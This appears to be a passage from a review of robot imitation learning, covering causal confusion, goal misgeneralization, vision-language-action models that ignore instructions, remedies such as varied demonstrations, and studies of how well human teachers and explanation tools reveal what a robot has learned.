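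$$\frac{P(\text{barrier rule}\mid \text{stops})}{P(\text{cone rule}\mid \text{stops})} = \frac{P(\text{barrier rule})}{P(\text{cone rule})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(\text{stop}_i\mid \text{barrier rule})}{P(\text{stop}_i\mid \text{cone rule})}$$

Each fraction in the product compares how likely one stop was under the two rules. On the training ground, every barrier has a cone, so a stop is equally likely under both rules and each fraction is 1. The odds therefore stay at 3 to 1 no matter how many times the vehicle stops there. Suppose she then lets the vehicle approach a barrier without a cone, where it would stop 99% of the time under the barrier rule and 1% of the time under the cone rule. If it stops, the odds rise to about 300 to 1 in favor of the barrier rule.

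Her demonstrations also fit both rules equally well, so something else, such as the model's earlier training, must have determined which one the vehicle learned. It may well have learned the rule about barriers. Neither the demonstrations nor the successes can show whether it learned the right one.

### From causal confusion to goal misgeneralization

In 2019, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this problem in imitation learning "causal confusion." A policy can come to depend on things that accompany the expert's actions instead of the things that cause them. To fix this, they trained a policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs, ran it with many of these subsets, and looked for the one that scored best. The runs provide information that the demonstrations lack.

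In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a simulated two-armed robot. The right arm had to pick up a red cube and hand it to the left arm. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration, always in the same places. An ordinary policy completed the handover in 89% of attempts with those cubes present but in 23% without them, although removing them should, if anything, have made the task easier. Without the extra cubes, the arm still touched the red cube in 87% of attempts but lifted it in only 54%. With the 2019 remedy, the robot completed the handover in 82% of attempts without the extra cubes.

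That robot fumbled, so anyone who cleared the table would have noticed the fault. By contrast, Shah and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in 2022 with an agent that stayed skillful while doing the wrong thing. It followed a bot that visited spheres in the wrong order.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later measured how many distinguishing situations it takes to prevent this. In one of their games, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting more than it needed. With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. The threshold was also about 10% in the game where the mouse's cheese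 is usually in the corner, but only about 1% in a game where the cheese was usually on a dish. In a different game, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough, though they didn't try smaller shares.

So the share needed depends on the task. These agents learned from reward on a very large number of levels, so the percentages don't apply directly to a robot that copies 20 demonstrations.

### Why a robot may ignore its instructions

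A vision-language-action model receives a written instruction, but it can succeed on a familiar task without using that instruction. If a drawer was open in the demonstrations only when the instruction was to close it, the robot could have learned to identify the task from the image alone. An operator who types "close the drawer" and sees the robot close it will naturally, but perhaps wrongly, conclude that it understood her.

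Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, use information theory to show why training may do little to prevent this. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for something certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. Let $a$ be the action, $\ell$ the instruction and $v$ the image. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the robot has the image, is the drop in uncertainty about the action:

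$$I(a;\ell\mid v) = H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell)$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity is also the drop in uncertainty about the instruction when someone who has the image learns the action:

$$I(a;\ell\mid v) = H(\ell\mid v) - H(\ell\mid v,a)$$

The last term can't be negative, and therefore

$$I(a;\ell\mid v) \le H(\ell\mid v)$$

If the image almost determines the instruction, the right-hand side is close to zero and the instruction adds almost no information beyond the image. Suppose images of a certain drawer are paired with one of two instructions, "open" or "close."

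| Share of the more common instruction | Most the instruction can add |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 95% | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

Even a balanced set of instructions may not help much, because one recording contains many images but only one instruction. Suppose two equally common instructions send the arm to different objects, and a recording has 100 images. If the arm is visibly heading for one object after the first 10 images, the other 90 already show which instruction was given. The instruction then adds at most 0.1 bits of information per image, averaged over the recording.

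The best policy that ignores the instruction has a training loss exactly $I(a;\ell\mid v)$ higher than the best policy that uses it. Using the instruction therefore lowers the loss only slightly. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model ends up ignoring the instruction, but their proof doesn't show that every model will.

A mistake that adds little to the training loss can still cause many failures later. Suppose 95% of the demonstrations show the drawer being opened, and the robot learns to open it every time. Its training loss is only slightly higher, but if half of the operator's requests are to close the drawer, the robot will get half of all requests wrong.

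### Swapping the fruit

A simple way to check whether a robot uses the instruction is to change only the words. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, August 2026) reports such a test on π0.5, a successor to π0, after fine-tuning on 5,000 simulated demonstrations of ten tasks. In one task, the instruction names a fruit and the robot puts it on a plate. The researchers replaced the fruit's name with that of another object in the scene, for instance changing "pear" to "peach." In all 10 episodes, the robot still reached for the original fruit, moving as purposefully as before.

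The robot might have produced this result by recognizing the pear and preferring it, or by going to the place where the target usually lay. To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the original instruction and swapped the positions of the target and another object. The robot grasped the target in its new place in only 3 of 18 episodes (17%). The score counted only successful grasps, so the robot may have tried to grasp the right fruit and failed in some of the other 15. Still, the swaps together suggest that the robot had mostly memorized a layout.

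Both tests were small and covered one task in simulation. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) found something similar with a larger test. Their simulated arm had to grasp the object named in the instruction from a table with an apple, an orange, a mug, a marker and a Rubik's cube. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training, and they kept the other two for testing. The robot had therefore trained with every object and in every region, but not with every object in every region.

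SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, grasped the right object in 44% of attempts with familiar combinations and in none with new ones. Its gripper ended up within five centimeters of the right object every time with familiar combinations, but only 2% of the time with new ones. A robot that picked one of the five regions at random would have been near the right object about 20% of the time. The much lower score suggests that the old associations were leading the robot away from the right object. It still grasped a wrong object in 31% of the new cases, so a casual observer might think it knew how to grasp and had made an odd choice.

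Emukpere and colleagues also scattered the objects over the whole table. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 90% with objects near their usual places to 2%. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no difference. The researchers mainly blame a failure to match words to objects, but in their own control with a single object on the table, and so nothing to choose between, the robot still succeeded only 15% of the time. Much of the drop must therefore be due to poor grasping. The test with new combinations is better evidence of how well the robot follows instructions, because there the robot only had to reach into regions it knew.

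### A memory that works as a clock

A shortcut can also be something outside the scene. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) studies policies that store images from earlier in the task, which a robot needs if it has to count. In one simulated task, the robot must pick up a cube and place it on a target a specified number of times, from one to five, then press a button. The main policy tested keeps 32 time-stamped images spread evenly over the elapsed time. It succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes, and most people would say it could count.

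The researchers then made the robot pause twice for five seconds. Success fell to 16 of 50, and in almost all the failures the robot pressed the button too early. No episode that required two or more repetitions succeeded. When the robot paused in the same way but the researchers kept the pauses out of its memory, it did about as well as it had without pausing. They also changed only the time stamps. Running the clock at one and a half times normal speed led to early presses, and running it at half speed led to extra repetitions.

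This is because the demonstrations proceeded at such a steady pace that elapsed time alone predicted the number of finished repetitions in 89% of cases. The policy could use elapsed time as an easier substitute for counting, and nothing in the demonstrations discouraged it from doing so.

This is a problem for the best defense of judging a robot by familiar tasks, which is that many robots never do anything else. If every barrier at the depot has a cone and always will, the cone rule does no harm. But even a robot arm bolted to the floor, with each part in its usual tray, can face a new situation when an operator pauses it to clear a jam, although nothing on the bench has moved.

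### Same demonstrations, different rules

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) show in *When Listening Becomes Easier* that two models can learn different rules from the same demonstrations. They trained several models on two simulated tasks, each shown from a different camera angle, so a model could identify the task from the angle alone. They then paired each task's instruction with the other task's camera angle.

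With the familiar pairings, π0 succeeded 70% of the time and SmolVLA 62%, so π0 looked modestly better. With the crossed pairings, π0 attempted the task that went with the camera angle in 99% of episodes, while SmolVLA never did. But SmolVLA completed the instructed task in only 10% of the crossed episodes, so avoiding the shortcut didn't mean it had learned the task properly.

They repeated this with a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or right target. In the demonstrations, the purple cup always went left and the green one right. A variant of SmolVLA with an older vision-language component succeeded in 95% of familiar trials. When the instruction and the cup's color disagreed, it followed the color 17.5% of the time. In another version of the task, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup went left. The same variant succeeded in every familiar trial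 and followed the visual cues in every trial where they conflicted with the instruction.

On familiar trials, the robot with the towel did slightly better. An operator could easily create the same situation by recording all the leftward placements in the morning and all the rightward ones after someone tidied up.

### More demonstrations of the same kind

When a robot makes mistakes, the natural response is to give it more demonstrations. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects shortcuts in a real robot that places a named object in a named container. They fine-tuned π0.5 on different numbers of demonstrations and measured its success on 50 layouts of the usual kind. They also looked for two faults in separate trials. In some, they held a distracting object near the robot's wrist camera, away from the path to the target. In others, they made the gripper close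 on nothing and watched whether the arm lifted anyway.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary success | Diverted by the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 74% | 86% |
| 250 | 36% | 70% | 84% |
| 500 | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 66% | 80% |

Eight times as many demonstrations raised ordinary success by 18 points but barely reduced the faults. The operator would see the robot clearly improving, without seeing that it still lifted its empty hand four times out of five.

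The two faults have different causes. In the first, the target fills the wrist camera's view during a normal reach, so "go to whatever looks biggest" and "go to the named object" usually agree, and more demonstrations don't change that. In the second, a successful demonstration always continues with a lift after the gripper closes, so an operator who never misses a grasp gives the robot no example of what to do after a miss.

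Liu and colleagues also checked how well ordinary success predicts such faults. They ranked 36 trained policies by success and by how rarely they failed the trials aimed at shortcuts. The correlation between the rankings was 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, so ordinary success is only weak evidence that a policy avoids shortcuts. A score that measured both whether a policy stayed steady under irrelevant changes and whether it responded correctly to relevant ones was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.72. This score required 100 test observations, carefully edited versions of each, and recordings of what an expert would do after the change, so it suits a laboratory better than an operator.

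### Varying the demonstrations

Several remedies work well in experiments, and the simplest is to vary the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues tried this with the red cube and found that the benefit depended on what they varied. Changing the colors and positions of the other cubes, but always using six, raised success on the cleared table from 23% with the original demonstrations to 34%. Using anywhere from one to six cubes, each number equally often, raised it to 91%. The table was never empty in these demonstrations, but in some it was nearly empty.

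An operator can do something similar without first suspecting that the robot relies on cones. She could toss a coin at each of her 20 stops to decide whether the cone stays. On average, half the stops would then be at bare barriers, and the chance that all 20 would keep their cones is $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million. She could do the same with anything else she can move. This is tedious, but it removes many possible shortcuts at once, including ones she has never thought of.

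The bound on instructions suggests a similar habit for robots that follow written commands. If three fruits lie on the table, she can demonstrate choosing each one from the same starting layout. The first image then gives no information about which fruit comes next, so the instruction can provide as much as $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits when the robot has to choose.

She can vary only what she can move, and she can't easily change the stripes on every barrier or the position of the vehicle's camera. Variation also doesn't always work. Zhang and An added pauses to the counting robot's demonstrations and retrained it. Pauses then no longer hurt its performance on the cube task, but only because it had become worse at counting without them. Changing the robot's memory so that it advanced with events instead of time recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining, but this relied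 on information from the simulator that a real robot would have to detect for itself.

Liu and colleagues had more success with targeted changes to the data. They edited distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, wrote more detailed instructions, and added segments of random and failed movements labeled with what the robot had actually done. With 500 demonstrations, the ordinary success rate doubled from 42% to 84%. The robot went for the distractor in 20% of trials, down from 68%, and lifted after an empty grasp in 24%, down from 82%.

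Adding distractors anywhere in the image, including in the gripper's path, resulted in 40% success, slightly worse than making no change, because the recorded movement was no longer the right response to the picture. An operator could avoid that problem by putting a stray object beside the path while she demonstrates. She could also record what to do after a missed grasp, which relabeled failures can't supply. Engineers would have to do the image editing and labeling.

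### Keeping information from the demonstrator

Another remedy changes what the teacher can see. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people watch through a real robot arm's cameras and steer it to insert pegs into holes of the same shape. In one condition, software masked the shape of the hole, so the demonstrators had to find the fit without seeing it. The robot learned from the unmasked images in both conditions, so only the demonstrators' behavior differed.

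After training on a square and a star, the robot that had learned from demonstrators who could see the hole inserted a plus-shaped peg in 20% of attempts and an ellipse in 17%. When the demonstrators' view of the hole was masked, the robot succeeded in 100% and 96% of attempts. A demonstrator who can see the hole puts the peg straight in, which teaches the robot about that hole. Without that view, the demonstrator has to search for the fit, and the robot learns a search that also works on other shapes.

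Zisselman and colleagues support this with a bound on how much worse a copied policy can do than the best policy for each task. One term of the bound grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the amount of information the demonstrator has about the particular task and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving the information reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. The bound also has a term for the quality of the demonstrations, so hiding too much from the demonstrator can make the robot perform worse. When the researchers blurred the demonstrators' view with random noise instead of a mask, a moderate amount of noise raised the robot's success on the new shapes to 96% and 79%. With the heaviest noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot succeeded 21% and 54% of the time.

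An operator could give demonstrations this way if someone else set up the mask, and she would need patience but no technical skill. Hiding information makes the teacher's behavior more general, but it doesn't separate two things that always appear together, like the cones and the barriers. If software hid the cones from her, she would still stop at every barrier, and the vehicle's recordings would still show a cone beside each one.

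### Training that looks for the exceptions

Software can also search for distinguishing situations automatically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods that favor levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse runs to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere, its shortfall is large, so the software trains it on more levels like that. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, the agents learned the right goal when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, while standard training needed 10%.

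These methods need a simulator, a reliable score for the true goal, and some way to come across a distinguishing level. The search failed if no such level arose and the software couldn't create one by editing others. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the best achievable score incorrectly. An operator with only a vehicle and an afternoon doesn't have these tools, but she can do the central step by hand once she knows which exception to set up.

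Gerigk and colleagues tried to discourage shortcuts inside the model. During training, an added component predicts the task from the visual signals alone, and those signals are adjusted to make its predictions less accurate. The instruction then becomes the more reliable guide to the task. With the crossed camera angles, π0 went from following the angle in 99% of episodes to never following it, and its success rate rose from 0% to 48%. On the real robot with the towel, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

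The method didn't always work. One of three training runs of π0.5 still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and π0.5's average success on familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers also had to choose how strongly to discourage visual cues for each model and task, partly by testing on the crossed pairings. An engineer could do the same for the vehicle only if they already suspected the cones.

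## How accurately do teachers judge a robot without help?

Teachers choose their next demonstration, and decide when to stop, based on what they think the robot has already learned. If they judged this well unaided, they would have little need for displays, explanations or outside reviewers. Few researchers ask teachers what they believe the robot has learned, and most infer it from how well they teach. This can mislead, because people who know what the robot can do may still teach badly, for instance if they run out of time.

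Sena and Howard, whose notation separates what a robot would do from what its teacher thinks it would do, ran two experiments of this kind with participants who had no background in robotics or machine learning. They scored each teacher by efficacy, $|R \cap B| / |B|$, the share of the task that the robot can do, and by efficiency, which is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations, $|b|$. A teacher who gets the robot to do 80% of the task with ten demonstrations has an efficacy of 0.8 and an efficiency of 0.08.

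### Guiding an arm through a maze

In the first experiment, 30 people taught a small robot arm to get through a flat maze about the size of a sheet of paper. They held the end of the arm and guided it from a start zone, past two obstacles, to a goal. The arm had to learn to do this from anywhere in the start zone, which Sena and Howard divided into 140 starting points.

Each person taught the task under three conditions. In the first, they saw nothing of what the arm had learned and gave as many demonstrations as they felt it needed. In the second, after each demonstration, a display showed the path the arm would take from every starting point, green if it would succeed and red if it would fail. The third kept the display and added rules for choosing the next demonstration, such as starting near successful paths in the area with the most failures.

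Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the display, and 14% with the display and the rules. Adding the rules made no significant difference. The display alone increased median efficiency by about 76%. Sena and Howard describe this as an improvement of approximately 180%, but that figure is the ratio of 13.4 to 7.6.

Efficiency alone is a poor guide to what the teachers believed. A teacher who stops after five demonstrations, with 38% of the starting points covered, has an efficiency of 7.6%, the same as one who needs 12 demonstrations to cover 91%. The first may have badly overestimated what the arm had learned, while the second has taught it nearly everything and may know that.

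The efficacy results are better evidence. Without the display, seven people taught the arm reasonably well, but most did badly and tended to give too few demonstrations. With the display, everyone came close to covering the whole start zone. People were told to give as many demonstrations as the arm needed to start from anywhere, so those who stopped early probably thought it already could, though some may have just wanted to finish. Everyone also seems to have taught without feedback first, so practice may have helped them when they used the display. They also had to guess what the arm had learned without having seen it attempt anything, which is harder than judging it from its attempts.

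### Choosing which attempts to watch

In the second experiment, Sena and Howard let teachers watch the robot attempt the task. They recruited 36 workers at a horticultural production site and had them teach a robot arm to lift plants out of a tray and drop them in a bin. These participants were close to field operators, since they were teaching a job from their own trade at their own workplace. The tray had 100 plant positions and each attempt took about 25 seconds, so watching the robot try every position would have taken more than 40 minutes. Each teaching session lasted at most 15 minutes, so the teachers had to judge the robot from a few attempts.

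Each group had nine workers, who taught the same task in three sessions.

| What the teacher saw while teaching | Mean efficiency, all sessions | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 12.78% | 11.35% |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.89% | 11.94% |
| Attempts at plants the teacher chose | 15.34% | 13.7% |
| Attempts at the four corners and the center | 23.54% | 27.04% |

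The improvement of about 169% that Sena and Howard report for the last group is again a ratio, meaning that the group's efficiency was about 1.7 times the average of the other three groups.

The workers who chose their own tests did little better than those who saw no attempts while teaching. This is evidence against relying on watching and correcting alone, because that approach depends on the teacher to pick revealing situations. After each session, the workers who had seen no attempts could name any plants they liked and watch the robot try to pick them. By the third session they had done this twice, but they still taught no more efficiently than before. Sena and Howard conclude that novices can't be expected to know how to test for generalization without training.

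Supporters of watching and correcting could argue that three short sessions are too few, and the results from the group that saw the corners and the center give this some support. In the first session, that group's lead over the workers who chose their own tests, and over those who saw replays, wasn't significant. By the third session the group was clearly ahead of everyone, so workers needed time to get used to even well-chosen tests.

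The five fixed positions worked because the researchers knew that the plant's position in the tray was what varied in this task. The workers could see that too, but the operator at the barriers can't see how much the cones matter, so her problem is probably harder than theirs.

Workers who watched the robot repeat each demonstration never pointed to one plant and then demonstrated on another, a mistake that happened three or four times in each of the other groups. The counts are tiny, but it makes sense that a replay would expose this mistake, even though it can't reveal positions that the teacher never demonstrated.

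### Did the teachers overestimate the robot?

Sena and Howard also counted what they call undemonstrated states, which they define as

$$B \setminus (R \cup b)$$

In the plant task, the gaps are positions that the teacher never demonstrated and that the robot still couldn't handle when the teacher finished. The researchers treat these gaps as a sign that the teacher overestimated the robot, because a teacher who knew about a gap would have filled it.

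The group that saw no attempts left 499 gaps, the group that saw replays left 619, and the group that chose its own tests left 485. With nine workers, three sessions and 100 positions, each group could have left at most 2,700, so the robot typically ended a session unable to handle about a fifth of the tray.

But the most efficient group, which saw the corners and the center, left the most gaps (827, or 31%). If gaps always meant overestimation, the teachers with the best information would have been the most mistaken. Sena and Howard suggest that these teachers may have stopped too early or run out of time. The second explanation is plausible because five attempts at 25 seconds each take just over two minutes, so after seven demonstrations a teacher would have spent nearly the whole session watching.

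The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The researchers could have done so by giving the worker a map of the tray at the end of each session and asking which plants the robot would pick correctly.

Teachers also gave ambiguous demonstrations, which added little or nothing to what the robot could do. The groups that saw no attempts, saw replays or chose their own tests gave between 39 and 54 of these, while the group that saw the corners and the center gave six. Sena and Howard attribute these repeats to teachers underestimating how much an earlier demonstration had taught. The same person could therefore keep teaching a corner of the tray that the robot had mastered while neglecting another that still needed work.

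### Can training make better teachers?

Novices who choose poor demonstrations may be able to learn to choose better ones. Aoyama and Howard (2021) tested this in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, with 32 novices and a simulated motorized pendulum. To teach the pendulum a movement, a participant only had to choose an informative pair of states, each a combination of angle and speed, and the computer filled in the right motor action for both.

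Half of the participants got a score for their choice during one round:

$$s = 100\,|\det \Phi|$$

Each column of $\Phi$ contains the features of one of the two chosen states, scaled to a length of at most 1. If both columns have length 1 and the angle between them is $\omega$, the score is $100\,|\sin\omega|$, which is close to 0 for nearly identical states and 100 for states that have nothing in common.

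The same score would also reveal the problem with the cones if somebody had listed cones as a feature. Suppose the features are "barrier" and "cone," each 1 if present and 0 if not. Two stops at barriers with cones both have the features $(1, 1)$, so they score 0. If the operator replaces one of them with a stop at a barrier without cones, $(1, 0)$, the angle between the two stops' features is 45 degrees and the score is 71.

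With the score in view, participants' choices improved by an average of 39 points, while the control group's got 4 points worse. Aoyama and Howard report up to 66.5% less error in what the pendulum learned, but the drop in error compared with the control group wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.062$). When participants later taught the same movement without the score, their improvement almost disappeared. Yet their choice of states improved by 35 points for a second movement that they had never practiced with the score, while the control group's got 1 point worse. It's hard to see why the improvement would carry over to a new movement but not last for the old one, so a larger study is needed to confirm the transfer.

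*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) reports stronger results from two experiments with 32 novices each, one with a simulated arm and one with a real one. The computer chose the arm's starting states, and participants drew or made a movement to show which way the arm should go and how strongly. In eight practice rounds, half of the participants then saw an arrow showing the correct action next to their own. The researchers measured error as the distance between the numbers in the rule the robot learned and those in the correct rule.

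| Drop in error for trained teachers | Simulated arm | Real arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced skill, last round with arrows | 69.40% | 88.26% | 78.83% |
| New skill, no arrows | 50.03% | 77.34% | 63.69% |

The best-known figure, 78.83%, comes from a round in which participants still had the arrows. Without the arrows, error on the practiced skill with the simulated arm was 51.47% lower than at the start, so much of the benefit lasted at least until the end of the experiment.

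The control group also watched the robot play back what it had learned, but they didn't improve at all with the simulated arm. Most of them varied the direction of their demonstrations but not the strength. They could see that something was wrong but didn't work out which part of their teaching had caused it.

This training wouldn't have helped the operator at the barriers much. She already performed the right action every time, but she chose the wrong situations to demonstrate. Zhu and colleagues didn't let their participants choose the situations, partly because Sena and Howard had found that people struggle with it. The arrows also require someone to know the correct rule in numerical form beforehand, which is possible in a laboratory but rarely in a depot. Neither training study asked people what they thought the robot had learned, so they may have become better at teaching it without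 getting better at judging what it had learned.

### Asking teachers what the robot understands

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), eleven people taught a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey. The robot copied the moves it recognized, but the researchers had programmed it to make one obvious mistake. Eight people said afterward that they had thought the robot understood fairly well until it first went wrong. Five credited its spoken responses, such as "ok" or "hmm," which it gave whenever it had registered a move. Nine considered themselves good teachers.

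Seeing a robot make a mistake can change a teacher's mind, which supports the view that people learn from watching. But in early trials, people sometimes missed the robot's mistakes or let them pass. One participant complained of losing focus while the robot repeated parts it had already learned, and then wondering whether they had missed a mistake. An operator watching her vehicle stop correctly for the fiftieth time may lose focus too.

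The robot's "ok" is one example of a wider problem described in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026). The paper classifies 20 published studies by how often the robot updated what it had learned and how often it would have seemed to the teacher to be doing so. In some, the robot learned nothing during the lesson, but scripted movements and glances made it look attentive, and teachers responded by exaggerating their actions and adjusting their timing. A robot may also constantly update what it has learned while its teacher notices nothing until the change is large enough to see.

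Dallas and colleagues inferred teachers' perceptions mostly from how each robot displayed its learning, and they chose the 20 studies from one reference list. Their work therefore gives a reason to be suspicious of attentive robots, but it doesn't measure how often people are fooled. It also covers whether and when a robot learns, while the operator at the barriers needs to know what the robot learned.

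In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tried to measure the gap between what a teacher means and what a robot learns. They had 150 people online teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle similar to sudoku, with tokens that differed in color, shape and size. In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and wrote down what they were trying to teach. The robot couldn't read this note and learned only from what all three tokens had in common or how all three differed.

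A language model compared the teacher's stated intention with the concepts the robot had learned in that round. The mismatch score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{learned concepts that the teacher intended}}{\text{all learned concepts}}$$

and it is 1 if the robot learned nothing. Suppose a teacher wants to teach "blue" and shows three blue tokens that all happen to be small. If the robot learns both "blue" and "small," the score is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. "Small" plays the same part here as the cones do at the barriers, and the teacher would find out about it.

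The score doesn't count intended concepts that the robot failed to learn. If someone tries to teach both color and shape and the robot learns only color, everything it learned was intended, so the formula gives 0, a perfect match. In a worked example, Richter and colleagues give this case a score of 0.5, which is what dividing by the number of intended concepts instead would give.

One group of 50 teachers got feedback based on this score, a second was told only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round, and a third got neither. All three groups also saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth round. On average, the robots reached 80.92% of the maximum score in the first group, 73.39% in the second and 68.31% in the third. The first group did significantly better than either of the others, though only narrowly better than the second.

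Yet the teachers didn't feel they understood the robot. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, all three groups gave average ratings between 2.06 and 2.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The group with the best results gave the lowest rating. People also tended to agree that the robot had "visual limitations," even though it only matched the tokens it was shown against a list of concepts. They apparently had the wrong explanation for its failures.

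Novice teachers may become overconfident mainly when everything seems to be going well, as it does for the operator on her training ground. The dance teachers thought well of their robot until it made a mistake, while the puzzle teachers, who were often very frustrated, knew they didn't understand theirs.

Interviews give some idea of what people pay attention to. In *What you need to know about a learning robot* (Beierling, Richter and colleagues, 2023), ten people with no technical background trained a robot arm to putt a golf ball by marking which of its strokes they liked. They then watched a recording and explained their thinking, mentioning the ball, the hole, and the speed and direction of each stroke. They knew that the algorithm used their ratings, but not how.

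An operator doesn't need to understand the algorithm to know what her robot learned. But people who describe a robot only by its visible movements will have trouble telling apart two rules that produce the same movements, such as the barrier rule and the cone rule.

### Reading a success rate

An operator could rely on a number, such as "this robot succeeds 80% of the time," instead of forming her own impression. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use such numbers. A robot foundation model is a general-purpose model that can attempt many tasks, and vision-language-action models are the main example. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. The rest saw 16 kitchen tasks from published robot evaluations, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate.

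Before each task, participants might be told the robot's estimated success rate, the way it was most likely to fail, or the same two facts about a similar task. Every combination appeared once, including no information. Participants rated their confidence in the robot and then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. Software picked the video at random, with the chance of a success set to the robot's real success rate.

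People were, sensibly, more comfortable with the robot when they saw higher success rates. All four kinds of information made them feel better informed, but only the estimated success rate for the task itself improved their predictions. Even with that estimate, they were right just 61.9% of the time.

The tasks had an average success rate of about 66%, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right more often than the participants were. Part of the shortfall may come from how Sheidlower and colleagues scored the answers. They never asked for a yes-or-no prediction, and they counted a neutral answer about the robot's chances as a prediction of failure. Still, the results give little sign that people could tell which attempts would fail.

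When participants were most confident, the estimated success rates they had seen averaged only about 76%. A robot that fails one time in four may be acceptable for moving carrots, but not for stopping at barriers. The figures shown to participants as the robot's own estimates were its real success rates. If a robot had to estimate its chances on a new task, its estimates could be wrong and mislead people further.

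Descriptions of likely failures didn't improve predictions, but most people found them useful. Someone told "It may drop the vase" knows where to put their hands, even if they can't tell whether the robot will fail this time. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf and regularly fail, and one of them wanted to know whether a failure could damage anything or hurt anyone.

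A success rate also depends on where the robot was tested. Nineteen of the online participants said that how much they relied on results from another task depended on how similar it was. One asked how the robot had done in different surroundings and how it handled unexpected obstacles. The operator at the barriers could usefully ask the same questions, because her vehicle's perfect record comes from the training ground. But she would have to judge whether the depot is similar enough, and someone who hasn't noticed the cones would probably say it is.

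### From volunteers to field operators

Most of these participants were volunteers who taught or watched a robot for less than an hour and lost nothing if it failed. An operator who will have to work beside her robot has more reason to be careful. She may also have weeks to get to know it, and experienced users in Zou and colleagues' toaster study seemed to anticipate the robot's failures. None of the studies in this section followed teachers long enough to see whether their judgment improves with experience.

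A maze has far fewer things a robot could learn to rely on than a camera image of a depot, so people who misjudge the maze will probably misjudge the depot too. But the arms in Sena and Howard's experiments learned only from a handful of demonstrations, whereas a modern pretrained model may handle every position in the plant tray after a few examples. That would remove the gaps the horticultural workers left but introduce others from data the teacher has never seen.

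None of the studies described here also ran the right kind of test, in which people teach a robot a task, predict what it will do in a series of new situations, and then find out how often they were right. Huang and colleagues had teachers judge a learner on two rules the teachers already knew, and Narayan had people predict the path of a robot they hadn't taught.

Knowing the job might help an operator more than these results suggest. The horticultural workers knew plants well, but their trade hadn't taught them how a robot arm generalizes from one part of a tray to another, which was the difficult part. Someone who drives through the depot every day knows that some of its barriers have no cones. If she tests the vehicle there, or sets up the training ground to look like the depot, she may include a barrier without cones even if she never wonders what the vehicle learned.

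## Do explanations reveal faults that nobody suspected?

An operator who doesn't know the depot may still get a warning from software that explains what the vehicle's network responds to. Researchers call these explanations post hoc because they apply to a network that has finished training.

Such an explanation could help her check a suspicion that the network responds to the cones, or draw her attention to the cones if she had never thought about them. She needs the second kind of help more, because an operator who already suspects the cones can move one and watch what the robot does. But a method that works well for confirming suspicions may not help operators notice faults they hadn't suspected.

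### Heat maps, influential examples and concept scores

A heat map colors the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small patch of the image and measuring how much the network's scores for the possible actions change. If $z$ contains the scores for the original image and $z'$ the scores after blurring, the heat at that patch is

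$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z - z' \rVert^2$$

Suppose a vehicle that learned the cone rule gives "stop" a score of 5. Blurring the cone lowers the score to 1, so the cone's heat is $\tfrac12 \times 4^2 = 8$. Blurring the barrier lowers it only to 4.8, for a heat of 0.02. The explanation therefore highlights the cone but not the barrier, even on a training ground where every test run has looked perfect. This is an advantage over watching the vehicle, because blurring the cone does roughly what removing it would do. However, the cone stands right beside the barrier, and a blurred patch could easily cover parts of both.

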